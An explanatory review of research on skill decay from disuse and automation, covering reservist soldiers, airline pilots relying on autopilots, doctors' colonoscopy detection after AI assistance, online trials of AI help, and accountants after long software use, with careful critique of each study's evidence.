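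Low motivation is another possible cause of poor results. Evans reports that most respondents to a survey of soldiers recalled in 1991 had negative attitudes about the recall, and that some infantrymen felt insulted to be back in a basic-training environment. An unwilling soldier might do badly on a written test without having forgotten much. Some people also do badly because they never had the skill. CNA's *Measuring Learning Transfer*, a study of initial training in the US Navy, points out that sailors may seem to have forgotten things they never properly learned.

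### Whether experienced workers lose less

The recruits tested six weeks after basic training lost around a fifth of their score. The typical infantryman recalled in 1991 had served for two or three years and then spent about six months in the reserve, yet Evans found little apparent decay in his company. Theories of skill learning would predict this if the experienced soldiers had practised until the tasks became automatic. But the two groups took different tests, and Evans had no comparable scores from before the soldiers left.

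Some of the combat engineers had served a full tour, while others had only completed their initial training. After the five days of retraining, 75 percent of the full-tour soldiers were proficient on the written test, compared with 53 percent of the others. In the practical tests, aptitude made no difference among the full-tour soldiers. Among those with only initial training, soldiers with higher aptitude scores did 90 percent of the tasks without errors or prompting, compared with 75 percent for the rest. Experience may therefore make up for lower aptitude on practical tasks.

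These scores measure how well the soldiers performed after retraining, not how much they had forgotten. The full-tour soldiers could have forgotten just as many points but done better because they knew more when they left, or because they relearned the material faster. To separate these explanations, researchers would need each soldier's scores from the day they left the Army and from their first day back, before any retraining.

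In a study of how digital skills decay, Goodwin and Dyer found that training, experience and knowledge each had no very large effect on proficiency. Years in a job may not help much with a feature that the person rarely used. Pilots who have stopped flying, for example, may have thousands of hours of routine flight but very little practice with a rare emergency.

Experienced workers stay above the pass mark for longer than new trainees, either because they forget more slowly or because they start at a higher level. The reason may not matter to an employer at first.

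## Airline pilots who rely on autopilots

Unlike the reservists, airline pilots work all year, but a long-haul pilot can log more than 600 hours a year and still almost never steer the aircraft without a computer's help. Any skill that fades in this job fades from partial disuse.

### Why automation removes the practice its supervisors need

The best-known account of the problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is mostly about industrial plants. It considers operators who once ran a process by hand and now watch a computer run it. Designers automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator to notice when the computer fails and to take over when it does. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

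An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing above and below the target. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, is especially likely to fade without use, so an expert who has only monitored the plant for years may control it like a beginner. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong, and the job then demands more skill than usual.

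Mental skills also fade without practice. People recall knowledge easily if they use it often, and they learn how an industrial plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. They also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have it, and may do badly even if their skills haven't decayed.

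Watching an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can judge only whether the computer's decisions look acceptable.

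The first supervisors of automated plants had been manual operators. Bainbridge worried that the plants were "riding on" these supervisors' skills, which later generations would never have the chance to acquire.

The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and it gives no rate of skill loss. It also treats manual and mental skills as similarly vulnerable, though research on pilots suggests that they fade differently.

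### Four months and two years without flying

The usual source for that difference is a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who stopped people from flying for four months and then retested them. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that in this study well-learned hand-eye skills were surprisingly durable, but the cognitive skills of recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

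Gardlin and Sitterley describe an experiment from a 1960 report. The participants were 26 undergraduates, although Casner and colleagues call them pilots. After four hours of classes, the students flew a 50-minute mission in a simple simulator either five or ten times. About 121 days later, the ten-flight group made errors on a further 16.5 percent of the procedural steps, and the five-flight group on a further 20.1 percent.

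The students' control of the aircraft had also declined. The five-flight group had become significantly worse at holding altitude, bank and airspeed, and the ten-flight group at holding airspeed. Students needed two to four flights to return to their old level, which is a lot for a skill they had learned in five or ten. The experiment suggests that procedures fade faster than control, but its participants had at most about eight hours of practice, so it is weak evidence of how much an airline captain would forget.

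*Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification* (Childs, Spears and Prophet, 1983) followed employees of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) who had just earned a private pilot's licence. The same examiner tested them in a real aircraft 8, 16 and 24 months later, using the test they had taken when they qualified. Across 27 tasks, the share of measures they got wrong rose from about 9 percent at licensing to 38 percent after 16 months and 42 percent after 24.

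Some participants also took about 48 hours of instrument flight training, at different times. The table shows the increase in the error rate, in percentage points, during each eight-month period.

| When they had most of their instrument training | Months 0–8 | Months 8–16 | Months 16–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first retest | 5.8 | 21.5 | 4.5 |
| After the first retest | 20.3 | 8.9 | 1.3 |
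| Never | 26.6 | −1.5 | too few pilots |

The early training delayed the loss of skill but did not prevent it. After the training ended, the early group lost about as much in eight months as the others had lost at the start. While the training lasted, it also helped with tasks the pilots had not practised. At the first retest, the early group made fewer errors than the second group on all nine tasks that the instrument course left out.

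This is stronger evidence than most studies of pilots provide, because everyone had a score from the day they qualified. But the groups were small, with seven untrained pilots at the first retest and four at the second, and pilots weren't assigned to them at random. The results also can't be converted into a half-life without a beginner's error rate.

Childs and colleagues concluded that the losses were greatest on tasks that combine thinking with control. Cognitive errors were common, and at 24 months every pilot failed to acknowledge at least one instruction from air traffic control. Hand-eye skills faded too. Performance on steep turns, which depend heavily on control, fell from 79 percent correct to 38 percent. The best-preserved task was the check before take-off, at 94 percent, and it was the only one with a checklist.

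### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Casner and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears in people who fly constantly but leave most of the work to computers. They recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, including 623 in the past year. Each spent about five hours, with a lunch break, at a NASA simulator, flying into Memphis, an airport most of them had never used. A copilot who was part of the experiment carried out routine tasks on request but did not offer advice or point out problems.

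A modern cockpit automates flying in layers. The autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrottle sets engine power. The flight director displays steering commands for a pilot to follow by hand. The flight computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and switches to each new leg, and an alerting system reports faults. Casner and colleagues removed these layers in turn.

To test hand-eye skills, the researchers left the route in the flight computer and had the pilots steer. In one condition, the pilots followed the flight director while the autothrottle managed speed. In the other, called flying on raw data, they used the basic instruments and set the power themselves. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale.

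All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in raw-data flying, but only two still practised it at all. Eleven at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on.

| Target | Missed with flight director and autothrottle | Missed on raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on arrival | 23% | 15% |
| Altitude on arrival | 10% | 10% |
| Speed on approach | 0% | 6% |
| Glide path on approach | 0% | 13% |
| Speed after abandoning the landing | 6% | 38% |
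| Course after abandoning the landing | 6% | 13% |

Casner and colleagues judged the pilots' hand-flying skills largely intact, though somewhat rusty. The exception was the climb after an abandoned landing, when a pilot has to add power, raise the nose and turn within a short time. They suspect that pilots missed speeds on arrival because they were confused about how the autothrottle behaves when the autopilot is off. With the autopilot on, which the researchers tested only on arrival, pilots missed 8 percent of speeds and 2 percent of altitudes.

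In the navigation test, pilots flew without the flight computer and its moving map. They had to navigate by radio beacons, an older method they had all learned but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 flew to it without difficulty, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. They had trouble later, when they had to work out where they were and what came next.

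Four pilots failed to start a descent they had just read aloud from the chart, and together they missed five altitudes by an average of 4,686 feet. Four set the wrong final course. Seven misplaced the point where they should give up on landing, three went below the minimum altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

That last result sounds worse than it is because each pilot had ten chances to make an error, just as longer Army tasks give soldiers more chances to fail under pass-or-fail scoring. Together the pilots made 27 errors on 160 items, so they got 83 percent right. But even one of these errors could be dangerous near the ground.

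Finally, the researchers switched off the alerting system without telling the pilots and introduced three faults. The pilot's own altimeter lagged, then the pilot's heading indicator drifted, and then every airspeed reading in the cockpit became wrong.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their altitude |
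| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their heading |
| All airspeeds | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault, but many kept following the broken instrument even though a working one was available elsewhere in the cockpit. All five pilots who did not cross-check the altimeter left their altitude. When the first stall warning came, 14 of the 16 lowered the nose but only five added power, and half the pilots eventually set off at least four warnings.

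The researchers counted a cross-check only if the pilot mentioned the other instrument or turned towards it, so they may have missed some glances, and a real copilot might have spoken up. Even so, the gap between noticing a fault and dealing with it is striking. Pilots whose airlines had them practise puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because they had rehearsed only a few familiar faults.

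### A deficit without a rate

Casner and colleagues attribute the navigation errors to disuse. That is plausible, but they had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that still navigated by beacon. Seven of 16 pilots misplaced the point for abandoning the landing, and we don't know how many of them would have done so in the year they last used beacons regularly. Disuse may therefore explain all seven errors or very few of them.

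The pilots had spent 73 percent of their flying hours in aircraft with a flight computer, which leaves an average of roughly 4,800 hours each in aircraft without one. Most of them had probably navigated without a flight computer for years, so it is unlikely that they had never learned how. But nobody recorded how good they had been or when they had last done it, and both are needed to calculate how fast the skill faded.

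*Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) credits Casner and colleagues with showing that cognitive flying skills decline by about 30 percent over four months without practice. Their study found no such rate, because its pilots had no measured break from practice. The four months probably come from the undergraduates in the simple simulator, whose losses were smaller and on a different scale.

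The mistake matters because Leonidov uses the figure to set a training schedule. If skill falls exponentially and 70 percent is left after four months, the monthly rate is:

λ = −ln(0.7) / 4 = 0.089

Skill then falls to Leonidov's minimum of 80 percent after −ln(0.8) / 0.089, or 2.5 months. Neither experiment supports that calculation, though practising every two or three months may well be sensible.

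### Whether hand-eye skills are really durable

The difference between the two kinds of skill in Casner's experiment is smaller than the summary suggests. When flying by hand on raw data, pilots missed 34 of 336 targets for speed, altitude and course, or 10 percent. When navigating without the computer, they made errors on 17 percent of items. These figures also depend on the tolerances the researchers chose. If they had allowed a speed error of five knots instead of ten, the hand-flying might have looked as poor as the navigation. The navigation errors were often more serious, though, since forgetting to descend is worse than being 12 knots too fast.

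Loose tolerances would also hide the loss Bainbridge predicted, in which people can still control the system but do it less smoothly. Ebbatson (2009) looked for that loss directly in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*. The thesis opens with an Airbus A321 approaching East Midlands airport in England. The crew chose to fly by hand but forgot to select a mode, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend. They switched the flight director off and continued on raw instrument data. The pilot let the speed fall too far, landed heavily and struck the tail on the runway. Investigators named inadequate manual flying as a significant factor.

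Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline. In a simulator, they flew an approach with one engine shut down, a crosswind, and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. Clouds then hid the runway, so they had to abandon the landing. A computer recorded how far they strayed and how they moved the controls. Examiners rated 22 percent of the pilots as tolerable but notably weak. On average, the weak pilots wandered from the runway's centreline more than twice as much as the others, although they had all just passed the annual licence check.

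In the previous month, the pilots had flown an average of 25 flights but only about three extended approaches by hand. Those who had flown more approaches by hand held their airspeed more steadily, with a correlation of −0.44 between recent approaches and variation in speed after adjusting for total flying hours. Total hours did not predict performance on any measure. Pilots with more experience of less automated aircraft used the controls somewhat differently, but didn't keep the aircraft closer to its path. A version of the study appeared in the journal *Ergonomics* as *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience* (Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues, 2010).

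Ebbatson compared recent practice with dozens of measures, so a few would have been statistically significant by chance. Twelve were, and in all 12 the pilots with more recent practice strayed less or made gentler control movements. The gentler movements fit Bainbridge's description of the expert who needs only a few small corrections. The true effect of practice may be larger than the correlation suggests, because all the pilots had just taken a licence check that included manual flying, so even the least practised had warmed up.

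Pilots partly choose how often they fly by hand, and the better ones may do it more. This is less of a problem in *Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hörmann, which compares pilots by the routes they fly. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach on raw data, with roughly equal numbers of captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets.

Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path, and fleet predicted performance better than any other factor. Long-haul crews make only a few flights a month, so they get little practice at landing, regardless of their attitude to autopilots. Recent practice was again a better predictor than total experience, experience on the aircraft type or time since flight school. In a later analysis, *Stirring the Pot*, Haslbeck and Hörmann found that recent practice and fine control were especially clearly linked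 in the long-haul fleets.

Pilots still aren't assigned to fleets at random. Long-haul pilots may be older and may fly aircraft that handle differently. The comparison also can't separate the effect of relying on the autopilot from that of making few landings. But the two studies have different weaknesses and both suggest that recent practice matters, so it is hard to maintain that hand-eye skills don't need it.

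Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent practice and how well pilots flew by hand, but their study was very unlikely to detect one because it had 16 pilots, only two of whom ever practised on raw data. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) reported that the basic instrument flying of 30 airline pilots fell below the standard for an airline licence, although the pilots rated their own skill highly.

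Airspeed control was a weak point in several of these experiments. It was the only skill that had become significantly worse among the better-trained undergraduates. Airspeed was also the target Casner's pilots missed most often and the measure most closely linked to recent practice in Ebbatson's study. One explanation is that holding speed is partly a mental skill. A heavy jet responds slowly, so a pilot has to set the power by predicting what the aircraft will do half a minute later. The expert pilots Ebbatson interviewed similarly described flying by hand as anticipating the aircraft instead of reacting to it.

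If that is right, pilots can go years without practice and still keep an aircraft under control on an ordinary approach, but they lose precision and anticipation. That loss matters most when the workload suddenly rises. Hand-eye skills would then last mainly in the parts of the job that need little thought.

### What the rules require

Regulators have long limited the time a pilot may go without flying. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot in the United States who carries no passengers can go almost two years between flights in good visibility. The limit for flying on instruments, which is mentally harder, is six months. Casner and colleagues attribute this difference to early research on forgetting.

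The two-year limit seems long given the results of Childs and colleagues, who found that pilots without refresher training had most of their skill loss in the first eight months. Those pilots were newly qualified, however, and someone with thousands of flying hours might lose less. Pilots also can't be relied on to know which skills they need to refresh. At the eight-month test, participants' predictions of their overall performance correlated with their results at 0.50, but their predictions for individual tasks were much less accurate.

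Limits on inactivity do little to preserve airline pilots' manual flying skills, because these pilots fly regularly but rely on autopilots. Regulators have therefore added advice on flying by hand, which Leonidov reviews. In 2013, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended manual flying in every pilot's recurrent training and, where practical, on ordinary flights. That same year, the FAA called for opportunities to fly by hand, and in 2017 it recommended that airlines allow and even encourage pilots to disconnect the autopilot as often as is safe.

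This is advice, but the regular simulator checks are compulsory. Leonidov describes annual proficiency checks under both regulators, in which manual flying is usually a brief part of a larger scenario. Neither regulator requires a set amount of hand-flying between checks. Since 2019, pilots have also had to train in preventing and recovering from upsets, in which an aircraft pitches or rolls far outside its normal range. That training covers rare emergencies, so it does little to replace regular practice at flying an approach.

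Despite the advice to practice hand-flying, many airlines discourage or even ban it on normal flights, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, an account of an industry survey. Pilots also worry that the airline's flight-data monitoring will flag them if they stray outside its limits. Airlines that use the data this way give pilots a reason to avoid the practice they need. The article also warns that simulators are forgiving and leave out real weather, traffic and fatigue.

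Caution about practising manual flying with passengers on board is reasonable, and it isn't clear how many accidents more practice would prevent. Leonidov counted 73 incidents and accidents between 2010 and 2024 in which crews lost control of an airliner. In 41 of them, reports cited poor manual flying, slow recognition of what the aircraft was doing, or wrong control inputs. But these categories cover errors caused by surprise and confusion as well as by lost skill, and an accident report can't usually show whether the pilot had once been more skilled.

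These studies also don't establish a minimum amount of practice. Ebbatson's pilots had flown between zero and ten extended manual approaches in the past month, and those who had flown more performed better on average, but nobody had assigned them different amounts of practice.

### Whether watching the autopilot counts as practice

Airlines would have less need to schedule hand-flying if supervising a computer maintained the relevant skills. When the flight computer picks a new point to begin the descent, the crew is supposed to check it with a rough calculation of their own, and when it turns onto a new course, they are supposed to compare the course with the chart. Pilots who always did this would be practising much of what pilots got wrong in Casner's navigation test.

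Casner and colleagues tried to find out how closely the pilots were following the flight. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else to do with the flight, or something unrelated. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20 percent of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5 percent when they had to do it themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76).

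The researchers interpret the results to mean that pilots who habitually stop following the flight lose the ability to follow it. This could be right, but the correlations support it only weakly. With 16 people, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. Data from one day also can't show that a habit caused a loss of skill over several years. Some pilots may have been tired that day, or may be less careful in general, and either would make their attention drift and lead to more errors.

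The pilots' minds seldom wandered when they were navigating for themselves, so a lapse of attention in the simulator probably doesn't fully explain their errors. This counts slightly in favour of decay, since many seem to have been trying to keep track of the flight and failing. But the same could happen to an attentive pilot who had never been good at keeping track, so this evidence doesn't replace the missing baseline.

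Even if close supervision preserves skill, pilots may not be able to sustain it. Werfelman (2015) notes in *Use It or Lose It* that a companion study of the same simulator sessions found that pilots' minds sometimes wandered during uneventful periods, although automation is supposed to free them to think ahead. Casner told Inside Science that pilots "get invited into the lull" when things go to plan. Bainbridge described this problem, and more reliable computers make it worse because they leave pilots less to notice.

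Requiring people to redo the computer's work can also make their performance worse. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators did worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. A crew on a busy approach may not have time to do both, though a crew in cruise usually does.

Pilots can monitor an autopilot in two ways that probably have very different effects on skill. Working out the descent point before looking at the computer's answer gives a pilot practice with feedback, because the pilot has to recall the method, apply it and check the result. A pilot who just looks at the computer's answer and finds it reasonable may not have recalled anything. Similarly, the weekly videos in the Fleet Command experiment helped only on an unfamiliar mission and did not fully substitute for playing.

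Following the flight director is also partway between manual and automated flying. The pilot moves the controls, but the computer calculates which way to steer. Casner and colleagues concluded that this probably isn't enough to keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp.

None of the studies of pilots described here assigned some crews to make their own calculations first and others to monitor as usual. Casner and colleagues call for research on whether active monitoring preserves skill and whether people can be taught to monitor better. Until someone runs that experiment, an airline that wants its pilots to be able to navigate without the computer has more reason to have them do it occasionally than to tell them to pay closer attention.

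## People who work with AI and are then tested without it

Casner's 747 pilots had no earlier scores, so nobody could tell how much their navigation had declined. The most debated study of AI and skill loss does include results from before AI was introduced. It followed doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Most patients have none, and a small one is easy to miss, so this work is more like looking for errors in a scientific paper than flying is.

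### Polish doctors before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Doctors still did some colonoscopies without it because the clinics were taking part in a randomised trial, in which the system switched on or off according to the date. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after it introduced the system, while doctors were getting used to it.

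The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients examined without it, or 22.4 percent. That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. If the two groups of patients were comparable, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients at their earlier rate, about 39 more than they did.

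On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which was higher than their unaided rate in the same months but lower than their unaided rate before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could affect how people read earlier trials. A trial that compares AI with unaided doctors who use AI on other days might overstate AI's benefit because those doctors have got worse at working without it.

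The decline varied between clinics and between doctors. Detection fell from 39.7 to 27.6 percent at one clinic but only from 21.7 to 20.9 percent at another. It fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 male doctors, which could be chance, and from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors. Those five account for about two thirds of the shortfall in detections, so the overall result depends heavily on a few people.

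### The objections

The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference. Before the adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma in the later period were 0.70 times those in the earlier period, and after it they were 0.69 times.

Unrecorded differences between the patients are more worrying. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI. People who had been waiting may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the reason for the examination is unknown for 37 percent of the patients examined without AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence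 in Colonoscopy*, adds that it isn't clear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the patients examined without AI in the second period.

The results with AI give some support to this objection. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection should have fallen both with and without AI. It did, although the fall with AI was small enough to be due to chance. Lost skill could produce the same pattern, but only if the loss was large enough to cancel the help the AI gave.

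Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might have tired or hurried the doctors. But the study left out screening colonoscopies, which had largely stopped, so the total workload may not have risen much. The study also did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. Knowing this would help, but a shorter inspection could mean either that the doctor was busy or had grown used to AI catching things.

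Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find it hard to reconcile real skill loss with the study's other outcomes, which did not decline significantly. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, and the number of advanced adenomas stayed at 0.06.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because the adenoma count fell by 20 percent, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the main detection rate fell by a similar 21 percent. The count varies too much between patients for a drop of this size to be statistically significant. The result for advanced adenomas is better evidence against a general loss of skill. But these growths tend to be larger, and a doctor who was searching less carefully would probably miss the small ones first.

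### Decay or attention

Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors had also kept practising, since they did 648 of the 1,382 later colonoscopies without AI.

The ACT-R equation gives a rough idea of how much they should have forgotten. Suppose that a doctor did colonoscopies at a steady rate for ten years, and that AI then took over half of them for three months and the doctor got no practice at all from those. Each past practice contributes t^−0.5, so steady practice over the last T years adds up to 2√T, in arbitrary units:

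- Ten years of full practice: 2√10 = 6.32
- Practice lost to AI in the last three months: ½ × 2√0.25 = 0.50

The doctor loses 0.50 / 6.32, or 8 percent of the total. If the doctor stopped completely for a year, the loss would be 27 percent. The equation describes how people recall facts, so it may not apply well to searching a moving image, but it suggests that three months of partial disuse should have little effect on an expert.

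A change in attention fits the timing better. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They call this deskilling, but the description fits a lapse of attention or effort. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. To explain the Polish results, this habit of paying less attention would have to carry over to days when the doctors could see that the AI was off.

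van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title, offer a related explanation that they call skill reallocation. Doctors whose AI reliably spots growths may spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. The letter argues that this is safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails, for example by scheduling periods of work with it switched off.

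But doctors at the Polish clinics already worked without AI for nearly half of their colonoscopies, and detection fell anyway. Either regular practice without AI does not protect this skill, or the decline had another cause.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their coauthor Yuichi Mori called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real. This is reasonable, and more cautious than much of the coverage.

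### What happened after AI was removed

If the doctors had only stopped paying attention, they should recover soon after losing the AI for good. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came close to testing this. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. (A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, and adenomas are one kind.)

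| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group got significantly worse. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the fall in the Polish doctors' unaided detection may be temporary, since those doctors were still using AI on other days.

That may be right, but the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 percent. They also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning and should have improved in the 17 months or so that passed, on average, between their first and last phases. But once the analysis allowed for which doctor did each colonoscopy, they had barely changed.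 (The table shows a rise mainly because the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase.) AI might therefore have slowed their learning without causing a visible decline.

Relearning could hide a loss of skill here too. Doctors were supposed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase, and the trial reports an average for the whole phase. If a doctor missed more polyps in the first ten colonoscopies without AI and then recovered, the average would hardly change.

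A Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and followed its doctors from 2021 to 2023. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients before AI was installed improved, and the others stayed about the same.

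This study was much longer than the Polish one, but it covered only one hospital and had no group of doctors who never used AI. Three years of experience could have improved the doctors' detection and hidden a small loss caused by AI.

The detection rate may also fail to reflect how well doctors find cancers, which matter most. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that the Japanese doctors found more cancers without AI than with it, 31 against 16. They suggest that AI might distract doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team answers that the numbers are small and that AI is unlikely to affect whether doctors see cancers that average two centimetres across. The team thinks unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely explanation. Distraction seems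 possible, but if it happens, it is a drawback of working with AI and not a sign that doctors have forgotten how to work without it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That study is decent evidence that experts can do worse without AI soon after they start using it, but weak evidence that they lost the skill.

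### Ten minutes of AI help

Randomised trials avoid the problem of changing patients. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them, with 1,222 people recruited online. In two, participants solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. In the third, participants answered reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admission test.

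The researchers gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant that already had the solution to each problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three final problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

| Trial (people analysed) | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
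|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test without knowing fractions. The analysis left out 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only six of the 191 who had AI, so more of the weak students remained in the AI group. The second trial excluded people based on a pretest taken without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The difference in skipping also shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

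People who had used AI gave up more often, but this explains only part of their lower scores. In the first trial, their skip rate was nine percentage points higher and their solve rate was 17 points lower. Even if they could have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap, and the same is true of the other two trials. The rest of the gap comes from wrong answers, though people who make less effort also make more mistakes.

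In the second trial, 61 percent of people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints and 89 percent for those who had not used it. The groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest was easy and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

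### Why this is not skill decay

These trials are good evidence that using AI can immediately make people do worse without it. But they don't show how fast skills fade, because people used the assistant for only about ten minutes and took the test as soon as they lost access to it.

Differences in practice probably explain part of the gap. While the AI group was copying answers, the other group was solving up to a dozen problems and seeing the correct solution after each mistake. By the final test, the people without AI had warmed up and perhaps relearned some half-forgotten rules, while many in the AI group were doing their first difficult problem by hand. So the AI group may have done worse mainly because it hadn't refreshed its skills before the test.

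Expectations may also matter. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people get used to answers that arrive in seconds, working a problem out feels like more effort. If so, a cash prize for correct answers should close much of the gap, but none of the trials included one. None included a later retest either, so the effect might disappear within an hour or build up over months of daily use.

Other trials tested what people learn while using AI. In a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues (cited by Liu and colleagues), high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed to work more like a tutor did less harm. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin at the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did an unfamiliar coding task. Those with an AI assistant scored an average of 50 percent on a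 quiz about the task afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in the code.

Those engineers can't have forgotten what they had not yet learned. The result still matters for verification, because someone who produces an analysis with AI may never understand it well enough to check it. But using AI doesn't always prevent learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of doctors who had trained with and without AI. It reported better quality measures for those who had trained with AI, but the study included only six doctors.

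### Accountants after a decade of automation

The best example of people forgetting a skill after long use of a tool involves older software that did not use AI. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

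The accountants' case fits skill decay much better than the Polish study does. The accountants had left the tasks to software for many years, and a lapse of attention would not make someone forget how to do a routine job. They also worked as accountants every day throughout, but that was not enough to preserve the skills that the software had taken over. Similarly, pilots who fly constantly can still struggle to navigate without a computer.

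The accountants' case can't show how fast their skills faded, though, because a decade is too long an interval to measure it. If the half-life of these skills was one year, the accountants would have kept 0.1 percent of what they had gained from training. If it was three years, they would have kept 10 percent. In either case, they would look as if they had forgotten how to do the work. To tell these rates apart, someone would have had to test them after a year or two. They would also have needed to know how many of the accountants had done the tasks by hand before the software arrived, since anyone hired later might never have learned.

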